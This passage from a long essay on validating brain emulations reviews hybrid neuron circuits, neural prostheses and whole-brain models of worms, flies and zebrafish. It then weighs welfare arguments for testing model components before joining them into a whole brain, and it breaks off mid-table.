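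*V* is the measured voltage, *g* is the conductance of the simulated synapse, and *E* is the voltage it pulls the cell towards. If *g* is 10 nanosiemens and *E* is zero, a cell at −65 millivolts receives 650 picoamps. When its voltage rises to −55, the current falls to 550, as it would at a real synapse. A prerecorded current would stay at 650 whatever the cell did. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes using this technique to give thalamic neurons in a slice the effect of thousands of cortical inputs. This replaces some of the input lost in slicing.

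The computer can also simulate a whole neuron and connect it to the living one. Le Masson and colleagues (2002), in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, did this with neurons that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. Normally, cells in a neighbouring part of the thalamus inhibit these relay neurons in a feedback loop. The experimenters used artificial cells for this role and simulated the signals from the retina. When the inhibitory feedback exceeded a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate and the relay neurons stopped following the retinal signals, much as happens in sleep. With weaker feedback, or with added noradrenaline, they followed the signals more closely.

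This experiment was done in a dish to study how the thalamus works, but the same setup could test a model neuron. An experimenter would record how the living cells behave with their real partner and then with the model. This would be worth doing because the circuit changes mode at a critical gain, so a model with slightly too much inhibition might look accurate alone but push the living circuit from its waking mode into its sleeping one.

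*Exploring spike transfer through the thalamus using hybrid artificial-biological neuronal networks* (2004) describes a larger hybrid, in which an artificial sensory input drives a living network that already produces sleep-like rhythms. Dynamic clamp is hard to scale up because each neuron needs its own pipette. The pipette also delivers current at a single point, whereas real synapses are spread along a neuron's branches.

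### An artificial cerebellum in anaesthetised rats

Electrodes outside the cells can connect a model to a larger part of the brain, though with much less precision. Two experiments did this with the cerebellum, which animals need for a simple kind of learning called eyeblink conditioning. The animal repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, and eventually learns to blink before the puff arrives. The cerebellum suits a replacement test because physiologists know where the tone and puff signals enter it and where the command to blink leaves.

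Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, tested their model in one rat, under an anaesthetic that prevented the rat's own cerebellum from learning the blink. Electrodes picked up the tone and puff signals in two structures that feed the cerebellum. When the model signalled a blink, another electrode stimulated the nucleus that controls the eyelid.

The model learns by changing a single number, *w*. A tone starts a trace that falls from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds, and the model triggers a blink when *w* times the trace drops below 0.2. At first *w* is 0.5, so the product never falls below 0.25 and the model doesn't trigger a blink. Each puff that the model detects at the right time after a tone lowers *w*, and a tone without a puff raises it. Once *w* falls to 0.25, the product reaches 0.2 after 140 milliseconds, soon enough for the rat to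 blink before the puff.

The rat received 190 tones with puffs, then 180 tones alone. Its first blink came on trial 29 and its first well-timed one on trial 118. Well-timed blinks began on average 50 milliseconds before the puff. When the puffs stopped, these blinks disappeared within 30 trials.

Some of this may not have been learning. Background activity in the structure that carries the puff signal rose during training and fell afterwards, which would have moved *w* in the right directions anyway. When Herreros and colleagues simulated the experiment with the timing of that signal shuffled, the model still produced a few blinks, but far fewer than the rat did.

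Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, put a similar model on a chip and connected it to three anaesthetised rats. The puff came 300 milliseconds after the tone began:

| Rat | Puffs the chip detected | Blink rate in the last third of training | Average start of blink after the tone began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | 45.2% | 313 ms |
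| 20 | 29% | 22.5% | 342 ms |
| 21 | 43% | 50% | 169 ms |

Rat 21 blinked most often, partly because its chip frequently detected puffs that had not happened, which lowered the weight too far. For the same reason, the rat was still blinking in 10 percent of trials at the end of the phase without puffs. In rat 15, where detection was best, the blink began at about the same time as the puff, whereas an intact rat starts blinking 100 to 200 milliseconds earlier.

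The correct behaviour also came partly from equipment noise, which is in neither the model nor the cerebellum. In an intact animal, the cerebellum's command to blink also blocks the puff signal, which keeps the learning from going too far. In both experiments, the stimulation that caused the blink drowned out the puff signal in the electrode recording. This interference made the blocking mechanism in Herreros and colleagues' model unnecessary, while Hogri and colleagues relied on the interference instead of building such a mechanism.

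Hogri and colleagues write that their findings do not prove that the model mimics how the cerebellum learns. The chip has one adjustable synapse, while the real circuit may use hundreds of thousands or millions. They also set the chip to learn within 60 trials, although a rat normally takes 300 to 500, so the chip's learning speed was not a test of the model.

### A prosthesis for memory

A prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories, has been tried in human patients. It uses a model that predicts spikes in one hippocampal area, CA1, from spikes in another, CA3. The model is a general mathematical description of how output depends on input, fitted to recordings from each patient.

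*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes how the modellers check its predictions. The model gives a probability of firing at each moment, λ(t). For each interval between two real spikes, they can calculate

z = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt)

If the model is right, the values of *z* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Checking this is a boundary test that allows for the randomness of individual spikes. A 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, reports that models for eight patients with epilepsy accurately predicted CA1 spikes in recordings not used to fit them.

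The closest thing to a replacement was an experiment in rats, described in *Memory Prosthesis*. Experimenters trained the rats on a memory task, then used a drug to disable the connection from CA3 to CA1. A chip running the model read activity on one side of the connection and stimulated the other. The rats succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the chip and less than 50 percent without it.

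In people, the device supplemented the hippocampus rather than replacing it. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) summarises a pilot study by Hampson and colleagues in which stimulation based on patients' own firing patterns improved memory performance by 35 to 37 percent over baseline. Stimulation alone does not seem to explain the benefit, since the 2026 review reports that patterns derived from the model worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

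Later work has moved further from replacement. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used static patterns that a model derived from each person's recordings to represent specific information. A static pattern may help someone remember, but it cannot respond to what CA3 is doing at the time, so it doesn't test a model in closed loop. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* states that a true prosthesis would have to replace hippocampal output as well as bypass damage. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describes memory devices as still largely exploratory.

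### What a working replacement shows

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, regards the hippocampal work as a proof of principle for brain emulation. In an interview with Muehlhauser, he argued that a modeller can draw a box around part of the brain, decide which signals going in and out matter, and find the function that relates them. Koene's *Where We Go From Here* (2019) describes the prosthesis as an attempt to emulate a specific patient's brain function, in a region chosen partly for its simple structure.

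Whether this counts as emulation depends on the level of detail. If the whole connection from CA3 to CA1 is a single element of the model, emulation at that level only requires matching the connection's input and output. But real synapses there change as the animal learns. Hogri and colleagues point out that the existing hippocampal models could reproduce what the animal had already learned but could not learn anything new. Such a model could pass a test today and gradually become inaccurate as the animal keeps learning.

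A device can also restore a function without copying the tissue, as an artificial pacemaker keeps a heart beating without working like the cells it replaces. The brain may even learn to use a poor copy. Brent Roeder, who works on the memory prosthesis, told Physics World that most brain interfaces have relied on the brain to work out how to use their input, whereas his group tries to match what the brain is doing.

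Better experiments could distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could compare the model with deliberately damaged versions, such as one with shuffled connections. If the damaged versions restore behaviour equally well, restoring behaviour is weak evidence of fidelity. The experimenter could also keep the model fixed and track performance over several days. Improvement would suggest that the brain is adapting. Recording from neurons that receive the model's output would be more sensitive than watching behaviour, because those neurons might respond abnormally even when the animal succeeds at the task.

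Failure can be ambiguous too. The chip detected only 29 percent of the puffs in rat 20, so the rat's poor learning may be due more to the electrodes than to the model. This would be a much bigger problem in cortex, because the cerebellar chip needed two input signals and one output, while a patch of cortex exchanges signals with the rest of the brain through many thousands of axons. Koene himself expects validation to be hard if researchers choose small pieces of tissue arbitrarily, and suggests starting with something like the retina or a very small animal.

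### The cost to animals

Anyone who favours testing parts first to prevent suffering has to count the animals used in the tests. Herreros and colleagues killed their rat with an overdose of anaesthetic to check where the electrodes had been, and the three rats with chips were killed for the same reason. For the visual cortex model, experimenters opened the skulls of 14 mice, let them recover for at least five days, and recorded from them while they were awake with their heads fixed above a treadmill. The hybrid thalamic circuits used tissue from ferrets and guinea pigs.

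These numbers are small, but they would grow with the number of parts tested. Testing 100 parts in three animals each would take 300 animals, not counting repeats or extra conditions.

Sparing the animals also conflicts with making the tests informative. The rats in the cerebellar experiments were deeply anaesthetised, so they probably felt little pain, but the experiments covered only that state. Hogri and colleagues say the next step should be tests in awake animals with cerebellar damage. Such tests would cover conditions closer to ordinary life but would harm each animal more.

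Modellers can reduce the amount of animal experimentation by reusing data. Because the visual cortex model has a shared core, experimenters need shorter recordings from each new mouse and can then run many further tests in software, but each new mouse still needs surgery. Human patients can consent to some tests, as they did for the memory prosthesis, but the researchers had already tried that method in rodents and monkeys.

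## What have models of whole small nervous systems shown?

One way to test a component that is hard to test without the rest of the brain is to model the whole brain at once. Nobody can do this for a mouse, but modellers have connected nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly's brain in simulations, and biologists have recorded from most of the brain of a young zebrafish. These animals provide the best available test of whether integrating components early leads to a validated model.

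### Worms that crawl in software

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, connects a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system to a simulated body. The simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that it cannot yet learn or follow a chemical or temperature gradient. The model neurons move the body but receive no signals back from it. The modellers had to estimate many properties of the worm's ion channels from other species, because physiologists have recorded from only a few of the worm's own channels.

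BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, closes the loop through the body and its surroundings. It reproduces basic sensory integration and the worm's zigzag path.

Only a joined model can show behaviour of this kind, because a circuit in a dish has no path to follow. But the behaviour is weak evidence that the 302 model neurons are right. Crawling is a rhythm, and the pyloric circuit shows that many different sets of neurons and synapses can produce the same rhythm. A stronger test would also compare the model neurons' activity with recordings from real worms, but these cover only about half of the worm's nervous system. One large dataset covers about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images per second.

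Other modellers have started from neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that could predict this activity for up to about 20 seconds. These networks have no body and produce no behaviour. Some other worm models do behave plausibly, but there has been little check on their neurons.

### Switching neurons on and off in a model fly brain

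In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a fruit fly connectome to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and spikes when it reaches a threshold. The connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and each neuron's transmitter, predicted by software, determines whether its synapses excite or inhibit. The modellers themselves set only how far a single synapse moves the receiving neuron's voltage, and took the other values from earlier work.

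The researchers first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Then they activated other neurons one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced neurons the same way to see which ones MN9 needed to fire. They could also activate and silence neurons in living flies, using light.

In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron in the model and in flies:

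| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 types, or 95 percent, but a model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right for 87 percent, because most types do not extend the proboscis. The model's results for extension are more informative. Of its 11 positive predictions, 10 were correct, and it missed 4 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis. The result also depends on how strongly the modellers drive the neurons. They used 50 spikes per second in this comparison, and at 200 the model made five more false predictions of extension.

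Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions against experiments, and 91 percent agreed. Without the screen of 106 types, 84 percent agreed.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Neuroscientists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. Activating them in flies did suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and the model had predicted that exception too. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae make similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) onto a neuron involved in grooming. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's effect. Modelling the whole brain had a clear benefit here, because a model of only the direct connections would have left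 those three neurons out.

The model's failures exposed mechanisms it lacks. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it does not have this effect in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the neurons that drive feeding. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to release. Flies also need a neuron called Usnea to feed, but the model's feeding response does not depend on it. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent, so the missing signal is probably a peptide.

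These tests cover a whole brain, but only in open loop. The modellers set how fast the sensory neurons fire, and that rate doesn't change when the simulated fly extends its proboscis.

### A body for the fly brain

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. An announcement reprinted by Human Progress described this as an emulated brain driving several behaviours, and said the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the result of the screen of 106 cell types.

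The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion vision and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and from the brain to the body.

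Few signals cross from brain to body in Eon's fly. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Eon's fly uses a handful, with two types for steering, one for forward speed and another for grooming. These act on controllers that other software had already trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual model feeds into the brain, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The company also says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover the fly's behaviour.

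The controllers can already generate walking movements before the brain model sends them any signal, so realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. At most, the brain model accounts for where the simulated fly goes and when it stops to groom or eat. Shiu and colleagues had already tested the feeding and grooming circuits without a body, and the video adds no new comparison with real flies.

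Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, illustrated the general problem by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into randomly chosen neurons among the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's synapses unchanged and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by rewarding better performance, to train a decoder that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the combined model walked much like a real fly.

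Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour faithfully even if its biology is inaccurate. They suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test one, and a reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that the worm's nervous system generates its own rhythms, which might have helped with walking. A behaviour such as visual navigation could be harder to reproduce without accurate biology.

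The sphinx differs from Eon's fly, whose designers chose descending neurons with known roles. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce walking, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model is better than a random network. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says modellers should check whether a random connectome produces the same behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that Eon's model is not a full copy of a fly and says he might prefer to call it an embodied model or a digital twin.

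### Doom, Mario and Beat Saber

In September 2026, Google and Janelia released version 1.0 of the connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, so a modeller can follow signals to the motor neurons instead of stopping at the descending neurons.

Programmers quickly connected a model of the fly's nervous system to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a version of Doom by Alex Wormuth in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment signal. In a similar experiment by Jessica Paquette, Super Mario repeatedly flies into a wall.

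Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration plays Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator said that the model was overtrained on one track and could not play others. It makes little use of its visual input, since a memorised sequence of movements is enough. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the controller can learn the game largely without the connectome. Some train the connectome's own connections, so the network that plays is no longer the one anatomists measured. Mineault still considers a full loop through an intact connectome an open research problem.

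A tester could check for these failures by blanking the screen, changing the track or replacing the connectome with a random network. If the score stays the same, the fly's wiring is not responsible for it.

### A loop with no trained interface

A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a loop without any training in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a different connectome, with 172,433 neurons from a female fly. They kept Shiu and colleagues' parameters and connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for movement.

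Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 sources of odour in nine arenas with walls:

| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The experimenters also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them after turning the fly's starting position by 30 degrees. During the replays, the fly reached 2 percent of the sources in an arena, compared with 94 percent when it started from the same position with its senses working. Navigation therefore depended on the sensory feedback loop, and no test of the brain alone could have shown this.

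The wiring contributed less to the steering than these numbers suggest. The movement rule works roughly like this:

turn = constant × valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The valence is a number that the software calculates from the mushroom body's output neurons. It is positive when neurons that promote approach outweigh those that promote avoidance. The brain supplies the valence, and a hand-written rule compares the two sides and steers. In a smaller test, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and fixed the valence at 1.44, and the simulated fly reached all three sources in every run. They acknowledge that although the wiring determines whether the fly approaches, they have not shown that it computes the turn.

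Their tests without the body are stricter tests of the brain model. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. Seven passed. In most cases a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input.

Several failures had identifiable causes. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the model it did not activate the jump motor neuron. In a real fly, electrical synapses also connect these two cells, but the connectome does not record them. The pathway worked when the modellers added a connection by hand.

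Joining the brain to the body also exposed a mistake that one of the pathway tests had not detected. The steering neuron DNa02 passed its test because driving it on one side increased the signals to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, stronger signals on one side turn the fly away from that side, but driving DNa02 turns a real fly towards the driven side. The real neuron seems to act by reducing existing activity, and a silent network has none to reduce. When the modellers added background activity, DNa02 did reduce the signals, though the result narrowly missed the threshold they had set.

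### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Using the rewired fly as a control is much better than having no control. Shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu and colleagues' model also provided a useful control. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. These comparisons can still unfairly favour the real wiring.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examines how this happens. Modellers often adjust the properties that a connectome leaves unknown until the real wiring works, and then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. Suppose the two wirings are equally good on average. Their scores vary with the unknown properties, with a standard deviation of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ*. If the modeller keeps only the fraction *p* of settings in which the real wiring scores best, it will appear to be better by

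σ · (1 − ρ) · λ(p)

The factor *λ(p)* grows as the modeller keeps fewer settings, from 0.80 for half of them to 1.75 for a tenth. With *σ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, keeping a tenth gives the real wiring a false advantage of almost 0.09.

Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias but may still give the wrong answer. In Liu's model of learning in the mushroom body, the real output wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version, on a scale where 1 is perfect memory, whether or not each wiring was tuned separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. When that share was about 44 percent, as recordings suggest, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the failure must come from the model. Other findings were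 the same under every method, including the benefit of separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment.

Minnick and colleagues did not tune anything, but their results may have a mild form of the same bias. They explain that Shiu and colleagues had set the synapse strength so that sugar would activate the proboscis in a model with real wiring. The rewired model used the same strength, and its mushroom body was almost silent. Stronger synapses might have helped, though the gap between 18 and 95 percent of the sources is large.

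### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The fly tests compare behaviour or the activity of a few neurons. A larval zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can record from most of its brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test based on one such recording. The recording covers 71,721 neurons over about two hours, during which the fish, with its head fixed, saw nine kinds of visual display. Contestants receive a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and predict about the next 30 seconds. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity. One of the nine displays is reserved for testing.

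Most of the first models beat simple baselines, but sometimes only narrowly. One baseline ignores recent activity and predicts each neuron's average response to the current display. Fewer than half of the model runs beat it when predicting the full 30 seconds from a few seconds of activity. Errors were concentrated in certain regions, including the pallium, which probably supports learning and memory.

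Nobody knows the lowest error that the brain's own randomness allows. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system has since designed a model that matches the best human-made one at predicting one step ahead, with an error of 0.0182, while using 190 times less computing. But accurate prediction one step ahead is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism, as the earlier no-change model showed.

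*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish with an exactly known circuit to test how misleading forecasts can be. The circuit's 36 units link what the fish sees to how it swims. An AI system searched for programs that predicted the units' activity, and the best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods. The program's accuracy fell sharply when the fish saw a new pattern of motion. It had replaced the real connections from an earlier stage of vision with false ones among the later neurons.

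The researchers then gave the system the connections between units, but not their strengths. The best program from this second search did much better on the new pattern, and its error in reproducing the effects of one unit on another was more than 30 times smaller. Without its visual input, even the true circuit made larger errors than a method that predicted the recent average, so a test that scored forecasts from past activity alone would have rejected the correct model.

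They recommend changing tests like ZAPBench so that models receive sensory neuron activity as input, use the connectome, and are tested on new kinds of stimulus. This should become possible for the ZAPBench fish because anatomists are mapping the wiring of the same brain. Real recordings will be harder to model than the simulated circuit, which was small, noise-free and fully observed.

### Finding the faulty part

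If a model assembled from 100 parts fails because one part is wrong, any of the 100 could be the cause. If two parts are wrong, there are 4,950 possible pairs.

A joined model can also succeed because its mistakes cancel. Suppose a signal passes through two regions in turn, and the model amplifies it 25 percent too much in the first and 20 percent too little in the second:

1.25 × 0.80 = 1

The output is exactly right, but both errors would show up in a recording between the two regions, or if the second region received its input from somewhere else.

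A test can also miss an error that doesn't affect its result. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In Minnick and colleagues' model, it activated 68 percent, and most of these cells kept firing after the odour had gone. The simulated fly still found 95 percent of the odour sources, because the steering rule needed only a sufficiently positive valence.

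A test of learning revealed the problem only because it included a control. When the modellers paired an odour with a punishment signal, all 20 simulated flies learned to avoid the odour, as real flies do. But they also avoided it after receiving the punishment signal alone. Their Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the punishment signal weakened the same synapses whether or not the odour was present.

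The search for the cause shows why it is hard to trace errors in a whole brain. Minnick and colleagues suspected a class of neurons that excite one another's targets in an early stage of smell. They silenced its 11 types one at a time. Silencing one type reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68 to 50 percent, and silencing any of the others had almost no effect. Adding up these separate effects gives an expected share of 40 percent with all 11 silenced, but silencing them together left only 3 percent active. Testing only one type at a time would have led the researchers to underestimate the class's effect.

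The modellers could recognise and trace the error because physiologists had already studied the components. Earlier experiments had measured how many Kenyon cells respond to an odour, and had shown that the suspect neurons excite their targets largely through electrical synapses, which the model treats as strong chemical ones. After they reduced the strength of these synapses to 15 percent, the simulated flies avoided the odour only when it had accompanied the punishment. The complete model helped show how the error affected learning, but a measurement of one component revealed the error.

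### How far the gaps of 2025 have closed

Because there were no standard evaluation criteria, Zanichelli and colleagues recommended in their 2025 report testing how a model behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. They also scored existing models on ten aspects, such as plasticity and neuromodulation, and none did well on all of them.

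Work from 2026 provides some of what they asked for. Minnick and colleagues set their criteria in advance, Liu describes fairer comparisons with shuffled wiring, and the simulated zebrafish gives modellers a circuit with a known answer. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for specifying emulation fidelity. But these efforts are separate, and two laboratories could still reach different verdicts on the same model because they chose different tests.

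The report also found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while detecting single spikes. Recordings in larval zebrafish covered about 80 percent of the brain, but usually too slowly to separate spikes. In ZAPBench, images are 914 milliseconds apart, and a neuron could fire many times in that interval. The new fly models do not change this, because they rely on better wiring maps, not whole-brain recordings. Nobody can yet compare a complete model with the complete activity of the animal it represents.

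Zanichelli and colleagues propose emulating small animals in detail first. They want researchers to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worm, zebrafish or fly, and use the results to learn which details an emulation needs before anyone attempts a mammal. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains. The fly models already support this strategy to some extent, because their failures showed that electrical synapses, background activity and neuropeptides matter.

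Some of what modellers learn this way may not apply to mammals. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar across individual flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A rule for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its wiring could therefore work throughout the fly brain and still need new tests in mouse cortex.

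## Does a need for early integration rule out working on parts first to protect welfare?

If modellers have to join up an emulated mammal brain before they know that its parts are right, the first joined brains will probably contain errors, and one of them might suffer as a result. The component-first order is meant to reduce this risk by having modellers build and test isolated parts, and correct as many errors as they can, before they run an integrated brain.

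Writers on the welfare of emulations do not seem to have explicitly proposed working on parts first, so any statement of the welfare argument for it is a reconstruction. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend something similar, but they do so because they expect small emulations to prepare the way for larger ones, and their workshop deliberately left ethics aside. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without producing partial ones on the way, and that AI developers could use the partial ones to build dangerous systems. If that is right, working on parts first has a drawback unrelated to the welfare of emulations, because it would produce many usable parts long before anyone had a whole emulation.

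The welfare argument can be put like this:

1. An emulation of a whole brain might be able to suffer.
2. An isolated part is much less likely to be able to suffer.
3. Early models contain many errors, and tests of isolated parts can find some of them.
4. Finding an error in a part therefore risks less suffering than finding it in a whole brain.
5. So modellers should look for errors in the parts first.

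Suppose a model of a mouse brain contains 100 errors, and each failed run of the whole brain lets the modellers find and correct one. Without testing the parts, they will have 100 failed runs. If they first find and correct 80 of the errors by testing the parts, they will have only 20. Real errors interact, so debugging would be less predictable, but tests that miss some errors can still prevent many failed runs.

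The number of failed brains could be large. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their fly vision model, and Isbister and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for their seven columns of cortex. Someone who worked the same way with whole mammalian brains would create dozens and discard most of them. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the main ethical issues in developing whole brain emulation.

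The claim that isolated parts are less likely to suffer is plausible but hard to check. Discover describes a similar problem that the legal scholar Henry Greely raised about organoids, small pieces of lab-grown, brain-like tissue. An animal in pain can cry out or pull away, but an organoid has no body to do so. An emulated patch of cortex also lacks a body. Its makers can read every variable in the model, but nobody knows which pattern of spikes in an isolated patch would amount to distress.

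### What Sandberg's principle implies for a part

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. As BioEdge reports it, the principle is that we should treat an emulation as though it might have whatever mental properties its original has. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

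The principle is a precaution and doesn't depend on showing that emulations are conscious. It also allows for evidence that they aren't. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the simulation is not close at all. He said something like an epileptic seizure might also mean there is probably no consciousness, though he thought this case was closer to worrisome.

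This kind of evidence makes it harder for a modeller to claim that an emulation is both accurate and exempt from welfare concerns. The more closely the emulation's activity matches the animal's, the weaker the grounds for treating the two differently.

Applying the principle to an emulated part requires deciding what the original is. If it is a slice of cortex in a dish, the emulated slice deserves the same treatment as the real one. Laboratories have rules about the animal a slice comes from, but they do not generally treat the slice itself as something that can suffer. If the original is the same patch inside a living mouse, it contributes to the mouse's experiences, but there is little reason to think it has experiences of its own. In either case, the principle gives a small part little protection, which supports working on parts first.

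It is harder to judge whether large parts have experiences. The hemisphere that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy produces sleep-like slow waves, which is some reason to think it has no experiences, but nobody can confirm this by asking it. Under Sandberg's principle, an emulation of that hemisphere should get the same benefit of the doubt as the real one, but it is unclear how much the real one should get.

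Better tests may also reduce the welfare advantage of isolation. A silent patch with no input seems about as safe as a model of cortex can be. To test its fidelity in place, a modeller would add waking inputs, neuromodulators and a model of the surrounding brain that responds to the patch. Each addition makes the test more like running a mouse's brain. A coarse substitute for the surrounding brain that reproduces only the signals at the border might avoid most of this risk, since Sandberg's principle concerns emulations and the substitute would not copy the brain's internal workings. But to respond correctly to everything an animal does, the substitute might need much of the brain's organisation.

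### Emulated animals at the mercy of their makers

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, raises a problem that would remain even if modellers could prevent needless suffering. He starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A if

- B lacks something it needs in order to flourish
- B can get it only from A
- A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if B has more possible suppliers, if the thing supplied matters less to B, or if something limits A's freedom to refuse. An emulated mouse in a single laboratory would be almost as vulnerable as possible on all three counts. It would depend on the laboratory for its body, surroundings and continued existence, and the staff could alter, copy or delete it.

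Chomanski suggests that human emulations could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or move to a jurisdiction that treats them better. An emulated animal could do none of this, because it cannot make contracts, explain what it wants or leave. He also doubts that existing animal law would help much. He says the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most, and a mouse is a likely candidate for the first emulated mammal.

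Chomanski's own proposal is to let other people sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep some of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse and also a financial interest in abuse occurring, a problem he thinks liability insurers might help to limit. But a lawsuit requires evidence of harm, and he acknowledges that it would be exceedingly difficult to establish whether an animal emulation is conscious.

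Validation makes this vulnerability worse because a thorough tester uses the powers that worry Chomanski. The tester silences regions, changes neuromodulators, restarts the brain from a saved state and deletes versions that fail. Doing these things to an isolated circuit is much less troubling if the circuit has no needs. Working on components first therefore also gives people time to set up protections before there is a vulnerable animal to protect. It cannot remove the problem, since even a healthy emulated mouse would still be vulnerable to its makers.

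### Three versions of "integration must come early"

Modellers could integrate early and still work on the parts first. They could test each part as far as possible, then join the parts even though the tests haven't shown that each one is faithful. Early integration conflicts with the component-first order only if that order requires proof that every part is right before any joining begins, and a policy for lowering risk doesn't need such a strict rule.

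How much the order can achieve depends on why integration has to come early:

| Reason for early integration | What tests of parts can do | Cautious approaches still available |
|---|---|---|
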